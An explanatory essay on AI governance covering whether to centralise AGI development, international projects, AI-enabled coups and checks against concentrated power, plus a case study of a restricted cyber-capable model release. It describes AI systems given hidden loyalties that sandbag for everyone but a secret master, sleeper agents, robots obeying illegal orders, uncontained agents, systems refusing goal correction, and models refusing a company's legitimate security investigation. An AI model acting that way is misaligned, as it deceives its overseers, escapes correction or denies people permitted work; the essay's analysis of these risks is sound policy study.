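Some readers of the essay objected that it had missed a simpler benefit of a single project, which is that each additional project building AGI is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If they all use the same methods, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance stays close to 10%. But several projects also give researchers more chances to discover a safe method, which a government could then require everyone to use. This helps only if the discovery comes before the least careful project builds something dangerous.

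How a merger affects racing with China depends on the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson expect that pooling Western chips could lengthen the lead and give the United States time to slow down later. China might respond by centralising as well. Under the earlier formula relating computing power to lead time, a merger that gave the American project four times as much compute as today's largest developer would add about six months to the lead. If China's merger doubled the compute of its own largest developer, China would regain about three of those months. If Chinese chips are so scattered that a merger multiplied that developer's compute by eight, China would gain almost ten months and the American lead would shrink overall.

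Even with a longer lead, the American government might not be more cautious. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder.

A merged project might not be faster. It would have more chips, but probably more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. How well a project is run depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, what data to collect and which experiments to abandon. If the speeds of five companies varied randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 20%, the fastest would typically be about 23% faster than average. A merger that reduced everyone to the average would lose that advantage. A merger in which the best-run company took over the others might keep it, but a government choosing the managers might not know which company was best run.

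Some critics of the essay expect centralisation to slow progress a great deal and see this as its main benefit, because it would leave more time for safety research. Someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China could expect the same delay and oppose centralisation because of it.

Security against theft is the strongest practical argument for a single project. If a spy needs only one of five equally good models and has an independent 20% chance of stealing each, the chance of at least one theft is 67%. A single project would be safer even if its importance attracted more determined spies with a 50% chance of success. But Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. If this cut the chance of theft to 5% at each of the five, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 23%. They also expect a single project to reduce the risk from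 minor thieves more than the risk from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to attack a single one.

The remaining factor is the project's own power. A merger would give it more resources than any one company and leave no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. With nobody to undercut it, it would have less reason to sell its best models widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have less capable AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay close attention to one project but not to ten. Hadshar and Davidson worry that all this would make a coup easier, and they doubt that checks written into the project's rules would hold once it was powerful. With no competitor for its customers to switch to, the project might face no penalty for ignoring its charter.

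### How far their verdict depends on the risk of losing control

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad overall, because it would concentrate power without greatly reducing the risk of AI takeover. They put the chance of disaster from misalignment below 10%, and say that someone with a higher estimate might reach a different conclusion.

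We can see how much this matters from the first section's formula, $D = m + x(1-m)$, where $x$ is the chance of losing control and $m$ is the chance of misuse if people keep control. Suppose that centralising halves $x$ and raises $m$ from 10% to 15%.

| Chance of losing control with several projects | Total danger with several projects | Total danger with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 17.1% |
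| 10% | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| 40% | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On these invented numbers, a merger is worse when the risk of losing control is below about 10.5% and better when it is higher. That threshold depends on the assumed changes, and would rise to about 37% if the merger cut $x$ by only a tenth. Since Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralising would reduce the risk of losing control by much, they would prefer several projects even if they thought that risk was considerably higher.

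Events since 2024 weaken one of their reasons. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western projects, but by the end of 2026 Congress had not passed such regulation, even though the heads of the leading companies were asking for it. The companies' pauses support their view a little, since competitors stopped briefly without a merger or a new law. But the incidents that led to the pauses show that competing companies had built agents they could not reliably contain, although a single project in a hurry might have done the same.

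Their argument also matters only if centralisation is avoidable. Rising training costs could reduce the number of companies, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that if revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI, a second builder could also make a profit. They also suggest that a government could stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At recent rates of growth, this would limit the leader's advantage to about eleven months. It would also spread dangerous models faster, so the government would have to ensure that the buyers' security was as good as the seller's.

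They think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well a government designs either. For example, a single project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, while many companies adapted and sold its models. This would end the Western race to train larger models but keep competition for customers. The companies could expose many faults in the models they received, but they probably couldn't expose what the project did with models it kept.

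### International projects and shared ownership

Several countries could also own one project together. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan, in which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them banned first. The plan failed largely because neither side would accept being weaker during the transition, and a country with a lead in AI would face the same problem.

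Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only an international body be allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states prohibiting such work everywhere else. If China and the United States both joined, they would lose their main reason to race. The consortium would also have the other advantages of a single project, such as fewer models to protect and fewer chances of an accident. But with no competitors to check its work, it would rely entirely on its members' inspectors.

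A project shared by the United States and its allies, but not China, would have more chips and talent than an American one, and Washington could not direct it alone. But China would still see a rival coalition trying to reach superintelligence first, and would have the same reasons to speed up, spy or attack.

Countries could also own unequal shares of a joint project. Several countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites, and each held a share. The American member began with about 61%, and its share fell as more countries joined. Hadshar and MacAskill have suggested Intelsat as a model for AGI because the strongest country could keep a large role while others still gained from taking part. Sharing the profits would weaken the motive to race, because countries would lose less by coming second. But it would do little to restrain whoever ran the project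 unless the owners could also see what the project was doing and stop it.

The table compares the likely effects of these arrangements with those of a purely American project.

| Project | Race among Western companies | Race with China | Who could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Mostly ends | Probably intensifies | The American government |
| American and allied | Mostly ends | Probably intensifies | Several friendly governments |
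| Includes China | Mostly ends | Mostly ends if neither side cheats | Governments that distrust one another |
| American, with profits shared abroad | Mostly ends | Eases if China trusts the promise | The American government |

How governments vote in a shared project matters at least as much as which ones belong. Suppose five governments review a dangerous training run, and each has an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger. The run goes ahead about 3% of the time if any one government can stop it, but about 97% of the time if all five must agree to stop it. Letting any one government stop a run would also block many safe runs, and a government that kept losing such votes might leave and build its own system.

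Governments might find it easier to agree on limits than on a joint project. Ya Libnan reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Hassabis supports it. Such a pact could leave the existing companies separate, so competitors could still expose one another's mistakes and no single management would control all the chips. The pact would have to cover every serious builder, and governments would still have to agree on what counts as control and who checks it.

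## How those who control superintelligence could misuse it, and whether fewer hands are safer

A pact to keep AI under human control would not settle which humans control it. A superintelligence that obeyed every order from a president or chief executive would satisfy the pact, and everyone else would depend on what that person wanted. Past tyrants needed many people to carry out their orders, but someone who controlled a superintelligence might not.

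### Why rulers have needed other people

Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse a ruler's orders, carry them out slowly or warn someone. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was organising resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

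This check often fails. 80,000 Hours points to the Khmer Rouge, who found enough people to murder a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Soldiers have also overthrown governments, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts were rare in mature democracies, which the report attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

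Needing help is an obstacle to a plot partly because helpers can talk. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 95% chance of quietly going along with it, the chance that all 100 do so is only 0.6%. If AI did the work of 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all keep quiet would be 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust, but even if each of the 100 were 99% reliable, the chance that all 100 would go along is only 37%.

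No AI system of 2026 could replace an army or a civil service. Forethought is concerned with later systems that can control robots and surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

The same systems would protect a new ruler after a coup. A general strike hurts a government because factories and offices stop, and it would hurt much less if AI ran them. The ruler could eventually use AI to replace even the allies who had helped in the coup, and would then not need anyone's support.

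### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The most straightforward danger is AI that openly obeys one leader. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to want military AI to follow orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When the two conflict, some robots carry out illegal orders.

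Forethought doesn't expect this kind of loyalty by default, because many people will push for AI that follows the law. But leaders will want obedient systems for everyday reasons, long before any of them thinks about a coup, and a war or other emergency could cut short debate about safeguards. It is also hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities accuse each other of breaking the law. Human soldiers would have to guess as well, but they would guess differently and some would refuse, while thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same choice.

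A president could also weaken democracy without using force. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every opposition politician for minor tax errors while ignoring the same errors among its supporters. AI would have replaced the officials who now object to such orders or leak them to journalists.

The danger of hidden loyalties comes mainly from the leaders of AI companies. A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly serves someone else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. At present, a chief executive would need many skilled employees to put a hidden loyalty into an important model, and one of them would probably notice or object. If AI systems did the research instead, the executive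 could give the order privately.

AI systems loyal to the executive could then build the next generation and make it loyal too. By the time a defence ministry tested a product, the tampering might be several generations old. The ministry might also have to rely on AI from the same company to run the tests. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve, and doesn't claim that hiding a loyalty is always easier than finding one. It worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data.

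The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. It doesn't require robots in the army or tampering with anyone's systems beforehand. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict them even among their own staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, and a president could demand one for national security. That small group could then use the AI to plan political strategy, design weapons or break into systems that the military already uses.

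Officers could exploit exclusive access too. Forethought imagines an army whose commanders mostly rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with clearance for the best hacking tools break into the adviser and make it tell every commander at once that a coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because potential opponents believe that resistance is hopeless, so the false report could lead to a successful coup. If the commanders used several independent advisers, the plotters would have to corrupt all of them at the same time.

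These dangers can reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could give an AI system a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect. A secretly loyal system could also do mediocre work for everyone except its real master, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities without anyone else knowing. According to Forethought, the risk is serious even with several leading companies but much higher if there is only one.

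Forethought calls the overall risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability, and its scenarios are hypothetical. They all require AI well beyond what exists, and most also require an institution to buy or trust a system it could have refused. 80,000 Hours notes that people planning a coup have a reason not to rely on an AI they suspect is misaligned. Better alignment would remove that deterrent.

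### Slower routes

Power could also become concentrated in a few people's hands without a coup. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes two ways this could happen. She also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the agreement between the two works isn't independent support for either.

One route is economic. If AI does most jobs, wages may fall while the owners of AI and other capital get richer. Governments would then collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies. A government that depends on millions of taxpayers loses money when it makes them poorer or drives them to revolt. If it got most of its revenue from three companies instead, it would have more reason to keep those companies happy. Rulers of some oil states already need their citizens' consent less because they live on oil money. Citizens would still have votes, but if technology advanced very fast, elections might come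 too rarely to have much influence.

The other route is through what people know and believe. Companies and governments may keep their most advanced AI secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without such AI to follow. People who rely on AI advisers could get advice that slightly favours the companies that made the advisers, possibly without anyone intending it. A rich actor could also target each member of a legislature with arguments, donations and offers of help tailored to that person. 80,000 Hours doubts that such interference would produce extreme concentration of power by itself, but the interference would make the economic route and a coup harder to resist.

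The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. Slower routes leave more time for correction, since voters can tax AI companies and anyone who distrusts one company's AI adviser can consult another's. A coup leaves less time but would be easier to recognise. If income and information shifted over twenty years instead, there might never be a single event for people to unite against.

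Concentrated power might still leave most people comfortable. 80,000 Hours mentions that AI could create enough wealth for everyone to live well, and that rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to silence critics. But those rulers would also have less reason to share the wealth, and nobody could force them to share it.

### When an obedient system is more dangerous

Misuse requires a system that obeys someone, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think that alignment necessarily makes misuse more likely. A system is always aligned with somebody, whom they call the alignment target. If the target is one company's board, the system gives no weight to anyone else. But a system perfectly aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would not help one part of humanity dominate the rest.

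Alignment can also be fixed or flexible. Suppose a minister builds a system to make trains run on time, and later decides to use the railways to deport a minority. A system with fixed goals would keep trying to make the trains punctual, while a flexible one would adopt the minister's new aim. Flexible alignment is therefore better suited to long and complicated plots. Fixed alignment limits misuse, but the system becomes misaligned if people have good reasons to change their minds.

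In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many of today's methods to make misuse easier. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to give the kind of answer the raters prefer, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to everyone, including criminals. Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

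Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can also make a model more dishonest. It requires access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model has and an ordinary customer does not. A customer who wants to misuse such a model usually has to trick it, while the developer can retrain it. Measures that stop customers therefore do little to stop the company's leaders, or a government that can give them orders.

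A sufficiently capable AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed in most cases. But safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. A dictator could use corrigibility to replace good goals with bad ones. A system that refused such changes would be safer in a dictator's hands but much more dangerous if its original goals were wrong. Requiring several independent people to approve any change to its goals would ease this conflict, because they could still correct the system together, but none of them could redirect it alone.

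Some research, such as work on robustness, avoids the tradeoff more cleanly. It tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when a user gives it strange or deceptive inputs, which makes the model harder to trick without giving anyone a new way to control it. Social measures often help with both dangers too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list slowing the race, having outsiders assess models before release, making liability for harm clear, and requiring companies to identify their customers. They are less sure about publishing the weights of powerful models, which lets more people misuse them but leaves less power with the few who would otherwise control them.

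Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few techniques. Their argument does not justify leaving AGI misaligned. It suggests that a company that reports progress in making its models obedient has dealt with part of the danger, and should also have to explain whose orders the models obey.

### Few holders or many

Someone who worries more about biological weapons than dictatorship may want as few people as possible to control dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely if only one actor had the relevant capabilities. Closed models also make misuse easier to catch, because nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using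 its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees.

The basic arithmetic favours few holders. If each holder has a 1% chance of attempting catastrophic misuse, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3% with three holders and 63% with 100. But an attempt may fail, and other holders with equally good AI may be the ones who stop it. Let $p$ be the chance that any one holder makes an attempt, and $b$ the chance that any other holder blocks it. With $n$ holders, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

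$$R(n)=1-\left[1-p(1-b)^{n-1}\right]^n.$$

The table keeps $p$ at 1% and changes only how good the defenders are. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Holders | Nobody can block an attack | Each other holder has a 1% chance of blocking it | Each other holder has a 10% chance of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% | 0.003% |

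With weak defenders, 100 holders are still far more dangerous than three, but with stronger defenders, 100 are safer than one. When each defender has a 10% chance of blocking an attack, the danger rises until there are about ten holders, because the extra holders add potential attackers before they add enough defence to offset them. The danger falls below that of a single holder only when there are 35.

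The tiny figure for 100 strong defenders holds only if they act independently. If they all used the same flawed software, one attack could get past all of them, and the danger would be closer to the figure in the first column.

Wide access to superintelligence looks much better as protection against a coup than against a plague. Someone who tries to seize a government has to overcome everyone who resists, so other people with equally good AI can expose the plan, protect their computers and fight back. A pathogen spreads on its own. Defenders with equally good AI might design a vaccine within days, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to deliver them.

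If each of three holders of superintelligence independently had a 10% chance of attempting misuse, and nobody could stop them, the chance of misuse would be about 27%. But holders may differ in how likely they are to attempt it. A company can vet a small group of users, which would lower the chance for each of them. On the other hand, the people who end up with unusual power may be those who wanted it most, and 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power will often have other bad traits.

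A sole holder is also much safer as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent one, because the risk of misuse adds up over time. If the holder has a 1% chance of misusing its power each year, its chance of doing so within a century is 63%, the same as for 100 holders in the first column of the table. Human dictators die, but 80,000 Hours warns that AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely.

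### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide how many people should be able to use a dangerous capability. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It had found new flaws in a browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer.

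OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, would get access next. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the first testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the organisations.

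Test figures for an earlier model suggest that access can differ widely between users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the public version answered 1.5%. The version for vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme answered 2%, so they had hardly more access than the public for the most sensitive work.

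There is a good case for the restriction, because defenders who get a powerful hacking tool first can repair the flaws it finds before criminals have anything as good. Forethought recommended this order of release in 2025. OpenAI later released an even stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, a programme for researchers who test systems by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and hundreds in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI told the owners, who patched them, so the few who held this capability used it for everyone's benefit.

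However, the restriction left some defenders without help. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but the models refused because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, later signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, arguing that defenders need capabilities comparable to those of attackers. Several of the signatories sell AI or the chips it runs on, but Hugging Face's experience supports their point.

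Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a fuller case for wide access. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, own more chips and can check their software before they release it. He also argues that attackers tend to avoid closed models, where the provider can watch and block them, so restrictions on those models mostly hurt defenders. In the table's terms, Saxe thinks the chance of blocking an attack is high in cybersecurity. That is plausible for a large company that repairs its own software quickly, but less so for a hospital that hasn't updated its old machines for years, because a defender who learns of a flaw still has to fix it.

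A wider programme is also harder to police. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics start-up's technology chief who looks for software flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours he had used an OpenAI model to find a severe flaw in a widely used operating system. He reported it, but a criminal admitted the same way might not have. Justicz thinks OpenAI has since made the programme's model worse at finding such flaws. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so access to its lower tiers is broad.

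OpenAI may not keep its advantage for long. Anthropic reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and weaken its safeguards. Anthropic competes with the model's maker, but the result is consistent with open models lagging closed ones by a few months. While progress stays at this pace, a restricted release gives defenders a head start but doesn't give anyone lasting dominance.

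Astra's hacking ability is far short of what a coup would need, but its release shows how a sensible precaution can give the strongest version of a capability to a company, a government and a few organisations whose names the public doesn't know. In explaining its safeguards, OpenAI discusses malicious users and a model that acts without permission, but not what would happen if its own executives or the US government misused their access. This is a realistic concern because intelligence agencies have long kept some software flaws secret in order to exploit them.

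OpenAI said it would monitor how the model performed in the first group and widen access once it was confident in the safeguards. But Forlini reports that the company regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, so it isn't a neutral judge of its customers. Forethought wants several parties to watch this kind of defensive work, so that nobody can exploit a flaw while pretending to repair it. An outside body could monitor the work through the usage records without giving more users access to the model.

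### Checks that don't arm the many

Forethought proposes setting rules for how people may use AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving more people the power to object. Most of these proposals would restrain the few people who control AI without giving dangerous capabilities to anyone else.

The basic rule is that AI should obey the law even when its owner tells it not to, and should refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into an AI. Developers could write both requirements into the documents that describe how they train a model to behave, and into their contracts with governments. A government can't change a contract by itself, though it could put heavy pressure on a company that needed its business. A law-abiding system also wouldn't protect against a ruler who changed the law first.

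Forethought tentatively suggests a more specific rule that would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers. This would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders, which saved the Russian parliament in 1991. It would also reduce military strength only slightly, since the country could still use robots against a foreign army. The difficult part is making sure that nobody can remove the restriction from weapons already at the border.

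Audits could find hidden loyalties if independent investigators had access to the model, its training data and the code that produced it. They would have to start with the AI that a company uses for its own research, because a loyalty could originate there. If an audit had a 30% chance of finding a loyalty in each generation, audits of five generations would find it 83% of the time, assuming the chances were independent. A loyalty designed to defeat one test might survive all five audits, so auditors need to use different methods.

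After an audit, the developer can have several outside bodies store a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its numbers. If anyone alters the model later, it will no longer match the stored fingerprint. Neither the audit nor the fingerprint lets more people use the model, but auditors with deep access could leak secrets, so they would need good security.

Several parties can each have their own copy of a system, or they can share control of one. Suppose that three officials each have a 1% chance of wanting to misuse the system. If each has a separate copy, the chance that at least one tries is about 3%. If two of the three must approve every sensitive use, the chance that two want to misuse it is about 0.03%. Joint control is therefore much safer than separate access when the main fear is an attack that nobody can stop, but only if the officials are independent. Three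 people who owe their jobs to the same president might all agree to misuse the system, which would raise the chance of misuse back to 1%.

Separate access to a capability is better when other people's use of it helps defend against misuse. Forethought would share AI that gives strategic advice widely, including with all political parties, so that a president could not outplan everyone else. It would give employees and auditors access to AI that does AI research, and keep the ability to design weapons within government, overseen by several bodies. As in the table, access is wide where defenders can do a lot, and control is narrow and shared where they can do little.

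Buying from several suppliers would protect a government against a hidden loyalty in any one company's products. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's AI, an executive who had corrupted one company's AI would still face the other two thirds. The suppliers would have to use AI from different developers, because three arms makers that built their robots with the same model could all pass on the same hidden loyalty. This approach would not require anyone to publish a dangerous model, but it would require several leading developers to survive, which is an argument against merging them.

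Having several suppliers, however, would not stop a president whom every supplier had trained its robots to obey. The remedy is to divide command, either by having different officers control different groups of weapons or by requiring several people to approve large operations. Even a small corrupted force might be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have succeeded when the rest of the army stood aside. Armies would therefore need to plan how the other systems should respond if some rebelled.

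Some of these safeguards could become tools for a coup. Forethought suggests autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch, but whoever held the switch could disable the forces that would have defended the government. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says oversight can stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Having legislators, judges and outside auditors share oversight with the executive would reduce that danger, as long as the executive did not appoint them all.

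A determined leader could remove many of these checks. Forethought expects them to help anyway, because many people who would seize power given the chance would not spend years creating that chance. The checks would also be harder to remove if they caused little delay and other powerful people had come to rely on them. Forethought wants developers and governments to start work on them now, so that they are ready by the time AI can help with a coup. Until then, a leader who tried to abolish them would still need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers.
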